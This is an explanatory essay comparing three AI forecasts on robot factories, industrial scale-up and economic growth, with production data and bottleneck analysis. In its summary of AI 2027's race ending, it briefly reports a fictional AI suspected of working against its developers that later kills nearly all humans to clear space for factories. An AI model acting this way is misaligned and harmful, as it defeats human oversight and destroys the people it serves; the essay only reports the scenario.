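# How AI 2027, Situational Awareness and Machines of Loving Grace depict factories, infrastructure and economic growth after advanced AI

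## The three texts and how to compare their claims about growth

Many people who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to overtake human experts soon also expect it to change the physical economy of factories, mines, power stations and laboratories. They disagree about how quickly this will happen, and three widely read texts set out the main positions. In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) describes an "industrial explosion", in which machines build more machines and production accelerates rapidly. He thinks human-made barriers are the main constraint on it. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei expects about a century of medical progress in a decade. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues (2025), is a story in which robot factories spread within a year or so of superintelligence, their word for AI much better than the best human at every cognitive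 task.

Most side-by-side comparisons of the numbers in these texts are misleading. The texts count from different events and measure different things, and one deliberately leaves out factories.

### Who wrote them, and what for

Aschenbrenner published his essay series in June 2024. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, and had since founded an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), put the series at 50,000 words in five chapters. The series is a sustained argument, mostly about AI itself. Aschenbrenner extends trends in computing power and algorithmic efficiency, each growing by his estimate about half an order of magnitude (a factor of three) a year. He adds the gains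 from turning chatbots into agents that carry out long tasks, and concludes that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible". He then discusses computer security, the control of superhuman systems and rivalry with China. He also infers how the wider economy will grow, but spends far less effort defending that inference than the trend lines.

Amodei runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, and published Machines of Loving Grace in October 2024. He wrote it to balance his own warnings about risk, and it describes a world in which everything goes right. It covers biology, neuroscience, economic development, governance, and work and meaning. Amodei lists robotics, manufacturing and energy among the things powerful AI could improve, but sets them aside to focus on the areas he thinks would most directly improve human lives. The essay's omission of robot factories therefore reflects its choice of subject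 and isn't evidence that he expects none. He has worked professionally in biology and neuroscience but calls himself an informed amateur on economic development, and he is correspondingly less confident about it.

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project on 3 April 2025, is a scenario that follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month until October 2027. A committee must then decide whether to keep using an AI that researchers suspect of working against them, and the story splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and the AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to stop and reassess, and a small group of executives and officials keeps control of a superintelligence that obeys them. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, is a former OpenAI researcher, and Scott Alexander, a blogger,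 rewrote the material as a readable story. The project's website describes about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. *AI 2027* says it aims for predictive accuracy, and it recommends neither ending.

A scenario has to put a date and a quantity on nearly everything, even where its writers have only a weak view. Kokotajlo and colleagues regard their forecast through 2026 as much better grounded than the rest. They think AI progress during 2027 could plausibly run about five times slower or faster than they depict, and they warn again at October 2027 that their uncertainty keeps growing. The robot factories come after all of these warnings, so a figure from the story's 2028 deserves much less weight than one from its 2026, though both are stated just as precisely. Amodei gives his numbers as ranges and calls them guesses.

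### Three clocks

In Machines of Loving Grace, Amodei's claims cover the 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" exists. He defines this as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it could come as early as 2026 or take much longer, and he set aside the question of timing.

Aschenbrenner treats the automation of AI research as the decisive event. Once AGI exists, hundreds of millions of copies could work on improving AI, and he thinks they could make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. In his account, superintelligence follows by the end of the 2020s, and the effects on industry come later.

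AI 2027 gives a month for each step. In the race ending, an AI that can do the work of the best human programmer arrives in March 2027, one that can do all the thinking in AI research follows in August, and superintelligence arrives in December. In the slowdown ending, superintelligence arrives in April 2028, and the push to build factories begins before then. In February 2028, the American and Chinese governments announce special economic zones, areas with lighter rules where AI directs the building of new factories. The best AI at that point is better than top experts at nearly every cognitive task but is not yet superintelligent.

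Powerful AI is thus a lower bar than superintelligence, and that alone might explain some of the difference between the texts. A shared phrase allows a rough check. Amodei sums up powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and *AI 2027* borrows the phrase for OpenBrain in June 2027, six months before superintelligence. If the phrase means the same in both texts, Amodei's year zero is mid-2027 and his window ends between mid-2032 and mid-2037. By then, in the race ending, the robot economy (the factories, mines, power plants and robots that AI runs with little or no human labour) has outgrown its zones, covered large parts of the ocean and begun to move into space. The match is loose, since OpenBrain's AI in June 2027 still relies on human judgement about which research to pursue. But shifting the start date by half a year would barely narrow a gap this large, so the texts must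 disagree about something else too.

In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander separates two sorts of bottleneck, a bottleneck being an input in short supply that limits output however plentiful the other inputs are. Some hold back AI, above all the supply of computing power. Others hold back automation, such as regulation or the time it takes to build a factory. If both sorts limit progress, AI improves a little, automates a little more of the economy (chip factories included), improves a little more, and the whole process takes decades. *AI 2027* rests on the view that smarter researchers will overcome the first sort by getting more out of the same chips. Aschenbrenner argues much the same, and Amodei assumes powerful AI at the outset. That leaves the bottlenecks on automation in dispute.

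### Growth rates and doubling times

Economists usually quote growth as a percentage per year, while people who write about robot factories prefer the doubling time, the time an economy or a stock of machines takes to double in size. If a quantity grows by a fraction *g* each year, its doubling time in years is ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*). A doubling time of *T* years means annual growth of 2^(1/*T*) − 1.

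| Annual growth | Doubling time | Size after ten years, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | about 20 years | 1.4 |
| 10% | about 7.3 years | 2.6 |
| 20% | about 3.8 years | 6.2 |
| 30% | about 2.6 years | 13.8 |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 |

The top row is close to the present. AI Futures Project puts the doubling time of the modern human economy at about twenty years, and notes that countries developing very fast, such as China, have sometimes doubled their economies in under ten. Doubling in ten years requires growth of about 7.2% a year.

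The shortcut of dividing 70 by the percentage is accurate in the top row but not towards the bottom. At 100% annual growth, it gives a doubling time of about eight months, when the correct figure is one year. Doubling times under a year also need careful conversion. An economy that doubles every six months is four times as large after a year, which is annual growth of 300%.

"Orders of magnitude" need still more care. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that economic growth in their story speeds up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of 32. Multiplying a 3.5% growth rate by 32 gives about 110% a year, a doubling every eleven months. Dividing a twenty-year doubling time by 32 instead gives seven and a half months, or about 200% a year. Both are fair readings of the phrase. A doubling time also leaves open how long the pace lasts. As the last column shows, this matters a great deal, because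 one year at 100% would double the economy while ten years would multiply it a thousandfold.

### Four things that can grow

All three texts put numbers on the pace of scientific discovery, though for different sciences. Amodei guesses that powerful AI could make the major discoveries in biology at least ten times as fast. Aschenbrenner's compressed decade is about AI algorithms. Kokotajlo and colleagues use a "progress multiplier" for the same field. In their scenario, OpenBrain's algorithms improve 4 times as fast in March 2027 as they would without AI help, and 10 times as fast by June.

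This kind of multiplier compares speeds and does not compound like a growth rate. *AI 2027* gives the example of a hundredfold multiplier in a field where human researchers would have hit diminishing returns after five to ten years. AI researchers reach the same point after 18 to 37 days. The multiplier also shrinks when it carries over to anything else. In the scenario's June 2027, algorithms improve ten times as fast, but AI as a whole improves only about five times as fast, because half of normal progress comes from adding computing power, which still grows at its old rate. If the multiplier shrinks this much within AI research, we should expect it to shrink a good deal more before it reaches industries such as steel.

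Another measure is the stock of robots and factories, meaning how many exist on a given day. Only *AI 2027* gives figures here. It describes a million new robots a month by the end of 2028 in the race ending, and a robot economy that doubles in about a year or less. The monthly figure is a flow that adds to the stock, and the doubling time applies only to the new sector. Suppose that such a sector starts at 1% of an economy and doubles every year while the other 99% grows by 3.5%. Total growth in the first year is about 4.5%, which few people would notice, and the new sector takes about seven years to match the old one in size. The robot sector can therefore double every year for quite a while before the economy as a whole looks unusual, and how long depends on how large the sector is when it starts.

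Physical output is what the economy makes in a year, counted in tonnes, vehicles or kilowatt-hours. Aschenbrenner expects American electricity production to grow by tens of percent by the end of the decade. That forecast is about powering data centres and does not depend on robots building anything. Amodei sets manufacturing and energy aside and gives no such figures.

Gross domestic product (GDP) adds up the market value of the final goods and services a country produces. Aschenbrenner thinks it could grow by 30% a year or more. Amodei hopes for 20% in developing countries, but he is less sure that AI can deliver economic growth than that it can invent technologies, because people constrain an economy in many ways. *AI 2027* describes GDP as "ballooning" and then "stratospheric" but gives no yearly figures. Kokotajlo's team was more specific in a later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which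 the United States and China agree to hold AI at the level of top experts for some years. The team regards this path as slow. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, report that annual GDP growth in the scenario reaches about 85% by 2032–33, doubling GDP roughly every thirteen and a half months, and that governments cap growth at one doubling a year.

The four quantities need not rise together. A cure for depression is a great discovery that needs hardly any new factories, and Amodei remarks that a world with most mental illness cured might look no different from the outside. In the zones of *AI 2027*, by contrast, most new capacity goes into building more capacity. This raises the stock of machines well before it raises what households consume, and it raises GDP early too, because GDP includes investment. A product that becomes almost free, however, counts for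 little in GDP no matter how many units the factories ship. Amodei's tenfold speed-up in biology and Aschenbrenner's 30% growth are therefore estimates of different things, and both could come true, or either one alone.

### The authors' dates have moved

Kokotajlo and colleagues have repeatedly revised their view of when advanced AI will arrive, and the *AI 2027* website carries some of the corrections. In July 2025 they reported changes that pushed back their median date for a superhuman programmer by a year and a half. In November 2025 they explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI at publication, but that their medians had been somewhat later. In December 2025 they replaced a faulty graph and added that co-author Eli Lifland's median for the superhuman programmer had been 2030 when the scenario came out.

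The forecast dates moved earlier again during 2026. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which would put the climb from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. They later raised the estimate to about 75%. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI. The group's mid-2026 update put the pace at 70 to 90% of the scenario's. Starting with that update, the group's forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it.

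In the newest forecast, from 27 November 2026, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027 and puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50% (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). In the same conversation, the AI researcher Ege Erdil puts that chance at about 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, had reported a week earlier that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as early as 2027. Amodei's dates have shifted less. In 2025 he wrote that a country of geniuses would arrive possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030.

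All of these revisions concern when AI overtakes human experts. They don't address how fast factories and power stations multiply afterwards, and software progress at 75% of the scenario's pace is hardly evidence about that either way. The arrival date does matter indirectly, because AI that arrived later would start with more robots, chips and generating capacity. *AI 2027* already assumes that by 2027, before any superintelligence takes charge, several companies have built large fleets of robots and the plants to make them.

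## AI 2027: robot factories within a year of superintelligence

In *AI 2027*, companies convert car plants to make robots, and the robots help build better factories. Within about a year of superintelligence, the robot economy is doubling faster than any large economy ever has. AI Futures Project gives a date or quantity for most of these steps, so readers can compare them with wartime industry and the number of robots that manufacturers ship today.

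### One building boom, two endings

In the race ending, the boom begins as an arms race. By mid-2028 the American superintelligence has persuaded military commanders that China is using AI to develop new drones, missiles and robots. In Beijing, the leading Chinese AI makes the same argument about the United States. Both governments create special economic zones in which AI plans the work, and Wall Street invests trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs to AI move to the zones for very high pay and a stake in the companies.

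These people do much of the manual work at first. The AI directs every detail of construction through their phones and augmented-reality glasses, which helps because its designs are generations ahead of existing ones. Some of the new capacity makes consumer goods and weapons, but most goes into building more capacity. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million new robots a month.

A treaty ends the arms build-up in 2029, but the factories keep multiplying. By late 2029 they crowd the existing zones, and new zones open around the world. Hardly anyone still trades with the robot economy, except in a few niches such as collecting old equipment and selling it for scrap. By early 2030 the robot economy has filled all the zones and large parts of the ocean. For about three months the AI spreads factories and solar panels over prairies and icecaps, working around the remaining humans. Then it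 decides they are too much of an obstacle and kills them.

The boom starts a few months sooner in the slowdown ending. In February 2028 OpenBrain, by then worth $10 trillion, begins buying car plants, which it can pay for with a fraction of a percent of its shares. It projects a million robots a month by the middle of the year. By May the zones are working, mostly as factories for robots and industrial machinery. AIs phone every supplier to track parts, and they watch every worker through a camera. The new robots are at least as dexterous as people in most kinds of movement, but there are too few to take everyone's job, and the Pentagon has first claim on them. In June the factories run around the clock with shifts of newly recruited people. AI 2027 gives no later production figure, so it is unclear whether output reached the projected million.

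In the ending where humans stay in control, robots are common in 2029, as are fusion power, quantum computers and cures for many diseases. Foreign aid and a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, end poverty even in developing countries. In 2030 rockets begin carrying people to settle the solar system. Unlike the race ending, this one does not include factories on the prairies. The technology is much the same in both endings, and the outcomes differ because of who decides how to use it.

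AI 2027 assumes that some delays remain even with superintelligence. In February 2028 the AIs design robots at superhuman speed, but "the bottleneck is physical" because somebody has to buy and assemble equipment, build the machines and move them. The AIs also still need some real-world testing, though less than human engineers would. In both endings, new medicines arrive every week but must still pass the Food and Drug Administration, the American drug regulator. In the race ending they get through faster than ever before, but the pace is "still excruciatingly slow".

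### From 100,000 robots a month to a million

American plants make about a million cars a month. AI Futures Project reasons that if OpenBrain bought and converted 10% of these plants, it might make 100,000 robots a month. The scenario projects a million robots a month, ten times as many, and the team doesn't explain the gap. Whether 10% of the car industry could make that many depends on how many robots a plant can build in place of each car.

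For the detailed numbers, Alexander recommends *How quickly could robots scale up?* by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Todd estimates robot output from car output by weight. A car weighs about 1,500 kg and a humanoid robot about 80 kg. If a converted plant can produce half its former tonnage, it can make roughly nine robots for each car it used to make. Converting a tenth of American car production would then yield about 940,000 robots a month, very close to the figure in the story. Todd applies the same ratio to the 90 million cars made worldwide each year and gets about a billion robots a year, a rate that could perhaps be reached in under five years.

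Estimating from floor space gives a very different result. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, start from RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot humanoid factory that the American company Agility runs with a target of 10,000 robots a year. They assume that the plant can achieve 60% of the target, or about 0.09 robots per square foot a year. Car factories make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot a year, so a converted car factory would make roughly one robot for each car it used to make. Converting a tenth of the American car industry would then yield about 90,000 robots a month, and making a million a month would take slightly more floor space than all the car plants in the country. RoboFab is still far below the assumed density, as it currently makes only 150 to 500 robots a year.

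Floor space is probably a better guide than weight for humanoids, which are light but have many joints, because assembly time depends more on the number of parts than on their weight. Readers raised this objection on the forum LessWrong, in the discussion *How quickly could robots scale up?*, and Todd accepted that he should have allowed a factor of two for it, which would cut the 940,000 robots to 470,000.

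*AI 2027* uses the word "robot" broadly, however. Its million robots include autonomous vehicles and specialised assembly equipment as well as humanoids. According to a footnote, many of the new robots cannot move around and are really new kinds of machine tool. A car plant needs little conversion to build self-driving cars. This broad definition makes the million easier to reach, but it also makes the figure less useful for judging how much human labour the machines could replace.

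### How fast the robot economy doubles

The zones' economy grows as converted plants make robots, which help build newer factories that make more advanced robots. These factories also make large numbers of solar panels and mining equipment, because the robot economy will need its own energy and materials once it is as large as the human one. AI Futures Project estimates that the zones' economy would double in about a year without outside trade. Trade speeds up growth because a young robot economy can buy supplies from the human economy and strip it for equipment, but this advantage fades as the robot economy outgrows its suppliers.

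The story's speed-up of 1.5 orders of magnitude refers to doubling times, according to a footnote, so a doubling time of twenty years shrinks to about 7.6 months. A doubling time of one year would be a speed-up of only 1.3 orders of magnitude, so the two estimates agree if trade makes up the difference. Alexander's example in Astral Codex Ten has much slower growth. He imagines a country choosing between half-hearted automation, with GDP growing 25% a year, and full automation, with GDP growing 50% a year. At 50%, an economy takes about twenty months to double.

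To show that a year is plausible, AI 2027 calculates that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year, and notes that plants and insects often double in weeks and bacteria in hours. The car comparison leaves out the mines, steel mills and battery plants that supply the factory, and a tonne of cars cannot build the next factory. The biological examples show that physics permits fast self-replication, but not when engineers could match it.

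The story's numbers for 2028 don't lead to the landscape it describes for 2030. At the density that Denain and Rivière assume, plants making 12 million humanoids a year would cover about 12 square kilometres. If mines, power stations and suppliers take up a thousand times as much land, the whole robot economy would occupy an area slightly larger than Jamaica at the end of 2028. A doubling time of 7.6 months allows two doublings by early 2030, enough to fill four Jamaicas. Covering even 1% of the ocean in that time would take about 300-fold growth, or a doubling roughly every eight weeks. The team thinks that doubling times could eventually fall to a few weeks, and the race ending seems to need something close to that during 2029. A reader could therefore accept the forecast of a million robots a month and still reject the crowded oceans, which are by far the bolder claim.

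### Wartime factories and the fivefold speed-up

During the Second World War, American carmakers switched to making aircraft and tanks. AI Futures Project uses this conversion as its model for 2028 and assumes that superintelligences could manage a similar one about five times as fast. The team calls this a reasonable guess that allows for bottlenecks, but says it is very uncertain. The speedup would come from management, since the AIs could be on a video call with each worker, explaining which piece goes where, while also talking to every relevant supplier.

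The best-known wartime example is Willow Run, a bomber factory that the American government asked Ford to build. Alexander recounts in Astral Codex Ten that it was producing a bomber an hour three years after the request. He credits nearly unlimited money and government support, talented managers, and Ford's existing ability to build and staff factories, all of which he expects superintelligences to have. Money would be easy to get, since in 2025 OpenAI was already worth more than all the American car companies except Tesla combined. A fivefold speed-up would cut three years to about seven months, but Alexander describes the claim as one year instead of three, a threefold speed-up, and he admits to being sceptical even of that.

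Willow Run was a new factory, and refitting an old one can be much quicker. Denain and Rivière find that a full refit of an American car plant can take 6 to 10 months. Ford converted its 3-million-square-foot Louisville plant from combustion to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months. Building a new factory takes 6 to 9 months at best in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Ordinary managers can already convert a car plant to make a different car in about seven months. A robot line would need different equipment and suppliers, and the plant would need time to reach full output after reopening.

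Tesla has been attempting such a conversion on a small scale. According to Shimabukuro (2026), a commentary written with the help of an AI model, the company stopped making Model S and Model X cars at Fremont, California, in early May 2026 and planned to start making its Optimus humanoid robot on the same line in late July or August. Tesla's CEO, Elon Musk, called the four-month conversion "an insanely fast speed" but would not commit to a production volume. Four months would be quick enough for *AI 2027*, but the forecast depends on how soon such a line could make robots in large numbers, and a planned start date is weak evidence of that.

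The growth of total output is a better test of wartime speed than any single plant. Denain and Rivière compare yearly growth before and after several sudden jumps in demand:

| Product | Yearly growth in output before | Yearly growth in output after |
|---|---|---|
| American fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold |
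| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | none | 4.65-fold |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | none | 1.7-fold |

Synthetic rubber grew fastest, but the United States still needed four years to build the industry from almost nothing. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth multiple became 1.4 to 2.2 times as large.

Kokotajlo had read the wartime record more generously. In the LessWrong discussion *How quickly could robots scale up?*, three months before *AI 2027*, he judged from a brief look at the data that combat aircraft production had risen tenfold within one or two years and then doubled annually. He thought that people alone, with wartime urgency, might raise output from 10,000 humanoids a year to a billion in five years. With superintelligence in charge, he expected output to reach a billion a year within about one year. Todd replied that the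 war economies had not achieved tenfold growth for five years in a row, though he found a further fivefold speed-up from superintelligence plausible. The published scenario is far more cautious, with 12 million robots a year, about 1% of the figure in Kokotajlo's comment.

The modern precedent in *AI 2027* is Colossus, a data centre built by Musk's AI company, xAI. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that Musk built it in about a tenth of the usual time. The scenario has almost a million superintelligences, each as far above Musk at this kind of work as he is above a normal construction manager, so they should do even better. But AI Futures Project takes Huang's remark "with a massive grain of salt", and says it would otherwise have projected much faster growth.

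AI 2027 is right to discount Huang's praise of xAI, since xAI was his customer and was installing equipment that other companies had already made. Colossus is decent evidence that large construction projects contain a lot of avoidable delay, which an AI manager might also remove. It is much weaker evidence about manufacturing, because a robot factory, unlike a data centre, needs a fresh supply of motors, gears and batteries every month once it is running.

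### Where a rapid build-up would stall

Denain and Rivière's forecast is close to AI 2027's race ending without the superintelligence. They suppose that robots suddenly become useful enough to create enormous demand at the end of 2027, when superintelligence arrives in the story. Human engineers and managers run the expansion, and the forecast mostly leaves out robots that help build other robots. They think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, that 5 to 10 million a year is plausible, and that anything above 15 million would need unusually good luck.

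If all the robots in *AI 2027* were humanoids, its factories would be making 12 million a year by the end of 2028. Superintelligent managers would have to do in one year what human managers could do in three only if things went very well. That requires at least a threefold speed-up, which the team's guess of fivefold would cover. But Denain and Rivière expect much of 2028 to be spent building factories, before those factories make many robots.

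Labour is unlikely to limit robot production. AI 2027 estimates that plants making 10 million humanoids a year would need about 40,000 construction workers and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them, and most of these jobs don't require advanced skills.

Parts are a bigger problem, especially precision reducers. A reducer sits between a motor and a joint and trades speed for turning force, so a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. In Denain and Rivière's simple design, six are planetary reducers, which suit load-bearing joints such as the thighs. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers of the necessary precision a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if no other industry bought any. Twelve million humanoids would need 72 million, or 24 times current output. Denain and Rivière consider an increase of 10 to 30 times plausible under extreme demand, but by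 2030. Torque sensors and high-resolution encoders, which measure force and position, would also run short, since current supplies of each are enough for only about 1.25 million humanoids. Batteries, cameras and wiring are plentiful by comparison.

Clever engineering could ease some of these constraints. Reducers need tolerances of micrometres, far looser than those of computer chips, and suppliers can make them without clean rooms. Robots with simple grippers need fewer small gears than robots with humanlike hands, and good software can make up for crude hardware. A superintelligence could also put many of its robots on wheels or bolt them to the floor, but it would still have to wait for suppliers to build the machines that cut the gears. On this evidence, producing a million robots of various kinds a month within a year of superintelligence is difficult but possible, while producing a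 million humanoids a month looks very unlikely unless the AIs find a design that avoids the scarce parts.

### Robot production in 2025 and 2026

The twelve million robots a year in *AI 2027* are about twenty times the current output of industrial robots. Factories worldwide installed more than 600,000 in 2025, 11% more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. China accounted for 354,000 and the United States for almost 38,500. The federation, an industry body, forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. At that growth rate, about 7% a year, installations would double in roughly ten years. About 5 million industrial robots now work in factories worldwide, and the zones in *AI 2027* would build that many in five months.

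Humanoid production is much smaller but growing much faster. Manufacturers sold about 7,000 full-size humanoids (taller than 140 cm) in 2025, according to a federation press release in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Denain and Rivière estimate production of all sizes at about 16,000 and find that it had been doubling every six months.

Nobody has a reliable count of humanoid robot shipments for 2026. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives three figures for the first half of the year. The research firm Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 shipments worldwide and Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000 for Chinese companies alone. Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026) reports that the market researcher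 IDC counted nearly 25,000, up 432% in a year. Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) describes a report by another Chinese industry body with the highest figure, more than 40,000 from China. The counts may differ because the organizations disagree about what qualifies as a humanoid.

In the most recent figures, Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) reports that AgiBot, the largest maker, had built 20,000 humanoids in total by September. At a million robots a month, the zones would build that many in about fifteen hours.

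| Type of robot | Output per year | Source | 12 million a year, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size humanoids | about 7,000 (2025) | LiveNews.co.nz | 1,700 |
| All humanoids | about 16,000 (2025) | Denain and Rivière | 750 |
| All humanoids | about 64,000 (pace of the third quarter of 2026) | Eastmoney | 190 |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 (2025) | Denain and Rivière | 150 |
| Industrial robots | over 600,000 (2025) | International Federation of Robotics | 20 |
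| Drones | about 16 million (2025) | Denain and Rivière | 0.75 |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million (2025) | Denain and Rivière | 0.36 |

The bottom rows show how much depends on the definition. The world already makes more than a million drones a month, but people don't generally call this an industrial explosion.

If humanoid output kept doubling every six months from its pace in late 2026, it would reach a million a month around the middle of 2030, even without superintelligence. But Denain and Rivière regard the trend as anomalous. It starts from a tiny base, and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. Counterpoint found that most of the growth in the third quarter came from robots that serve the public in places like parks and shops. The federation adds in a press release on LiveNews.co.nz that many humanoids still need a remote human operator,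 and that the business case is weak, particularly in industry. Robots that serve the public count towards production figures, but the loop in *AI 2027* requires robots that can build more factories.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about how soon that will change. Lee, a journalist who covers self-driving cars, expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from the first humanoid with a person's physical abilities to the production of at least 100 million that are cheap and easy to repair. He points to Starship's delivery robots, which worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere when he first wrote about them, but still hadn't six years later. Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluator METR, thinks humanoids are held back more by their AI than by their bodies, so better AI would quickly make existing designs useful. She thinks it more likely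 than not that within ten years AI will be able to maintain and expand itself without human labour, while Lee puts the chance of that happening within twenty years below 10%.

Lee also worries about repairs, which affect the doubling time. A stock of robots that doubles every year grows at a continuous rate of 69% a year (ln 2 = 0.69). If each robot lasts three years, as Todd assumes, factories must also replace a third of the stock each year, so they must make about one and a half times as many robots as they would if robots never wore out. If robots last only a year, which Kokotajlo considered possible for early models, factories must make almost two and a half times as many. Heavy use makes short lifespans more likely. One reader in the LessWrong discussion calculated that a car driven 20 hours a day would cover about a million miles in three years.

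Lee does accept that an AI could run a society through people wearing cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost. He guesses that this would take tens of millions of people, and he hopes they would refuse. The zones in both endings of *AI 2027* begin in much this way, so the boom could start before the robots are very good if enough people take the jobs.

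## Situational Awareness: an industrial explosion slowed by human barriers

Aschenbrenner's industrial explosion looks much like the robot economy of *AI 2027*, including the early stage in which AI directs human workers, but he describes it in far less detail. The second chapter of *Situational Awareness*, "From AGI to Superintelligence", covers the explosion in a paragraph, a table and a footnote, and doesn't estimate the number of robots. Most of his argument concerns the earlier steps, so the forecast for industry depends on whether each of those steps leads to the next.

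### From automated research to robot factories

The sequence begins with AI research, which can be done entirely on a computer. Researchers read papers, think of ideas, write code, run experiments and interpret the results. Aschenbrenner agrees with economists that automating most of an economy turns the remaining jobs into a bottleneck, but he argues that AI only has to automate this one small part of the economy to start the sequence, and that people may still be getting haircuts as normal. In the slower of his two timelines, AI speeds up AI research by a factor of 1.5 to 2 in 2026–27, more than 3 in 2027–28 and 10 or more in 2028–29, which leads to superintelligence.

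Situational Awareness predicts that superintelligent AI will then remove the weaknesses that still keep AI out of some office jobs, and will solve robotics. A billion AI scientists, engineers and robot technicians, some in bodies that move at ten times human speed, will make rapid advances in many fields. Once machines can do all human labour, factories will build more factories, and the industrial explosion will begin. Aschenbrenner expects this to happen over the 2030s but calls his error bars "extremely large".

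Inside a factory, people run everything at first, then AI directs people who do the physical work, and finally swarms of robots run the plant. Aschenbrenner described the middle stage to Patel in a June 2024 interview, *Leopold Aschenbrenner*. Workers wear smart glasses and earphones, and the AI's instructions let any of them do a skilled technician's work. He thought this would immediately help American chip plants, which are short of skilled workers. He expected the stage to last only "a very brief period" before the robots came, but Lee thinks it could last a decade or more. Until robots take over, the number of willing workers limits the number of factories.

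AI research can take off while the rest of the economy, haircuts included, stays as it is, but a self-replicating factory needs machines for every job from the mine to the loading dock. If robots can do 90% of those jobs, the people doing the other 10% become the bottleneck, as some economists argue.

Aschenbrenner's own numbers give another reason for doubt. He supposes that automation increases the research effort at an AI company about a million times, yet he expects progress to be only about ten times as fast, which he calls conservative, because the researchers share a limited supply of chips for their experiments. He picked AI research for its lack of physical obstacles, but he forecasts at least the same speed-up for technology in general, where experiments need prototypes, laboratories and test tracks. He argues in a footnote that superintelligences would do as much as possible in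 simulation. That may work for some fields, but he doesn't show why the others should keep up with software.

### Is robotics mainly a software problem?

Aschenbrenner used to believe that robots would limit what superintelligence could do in industry. He changed his mind because he came to see robotics as a machine learning problem. He writes in Situational Awareness that robot hardware is "well on its way to being solved". Language models could first learn from an entire internet of text, but no comparable record of movement exists. Engineers therefore have to start with a model trained on text and images and add simulation, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, in which the robot learns by trial and error. If people haven't made this work by the time AGI arrives, hundreds of millions of AI researchers can work on it.

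Situational Awareness allows "a few years of delay" for robots. That time is for solving the learning problem, running tests in the physical world, which are slower than tests in simulation, and building the first robots by ordinary means before robots can build factories.

An article in the science magazine Nautilus objects that no algorithm, however good, can learn from data that doesn't exist. Robots could collect the data, but only if they were already capable, and they would need the data to become capable. I don't think this problem is as serious as it looks, since clumsy robots can collect data too.

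People in AI-directed factories could also gather data by wearing glasses that record how their hands do each job. But both would gather data only as fast as real objects move, so the objection still applies to how many years the step would take.

The claim about hardware is more plausible for designs than for the supply of parts. Better software would not produce the millions of precision reducers that Denain and Rivière found missing, although the few years Aschenbrenner allows are meant to cover some of that work. One good robot body may also not be enough. Palihapitiya (2026), in *Physical AI*, contrasts Musk's bet on humanoids with that of Travis Kalanick, whose company Atoms builds industrial AI. Kalanick thinks humanoids suit small-scale tasks in places designed for people, while industrial work needs machines built for one job. If he is right, engineers must design and build new hardware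 for each kind of work, and a software breakthrough would spread through industry more slowly.

Palihapitiya cites research by Anthropic which found that robots are currently cheaper than people for only 0.3% of American working time. Better software would raise that share by getting more work out of each robot, but robots would probably also have to become cheaper, which mass production might make possible. Musk told investors on 21 October 2026 that Tesla had begun early production at Fremont, on a line designed to make a million humanoids a year.

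AI may also succeed at simple tasks long before full automation. Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, told Patel he expects that in 2027 AI will control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

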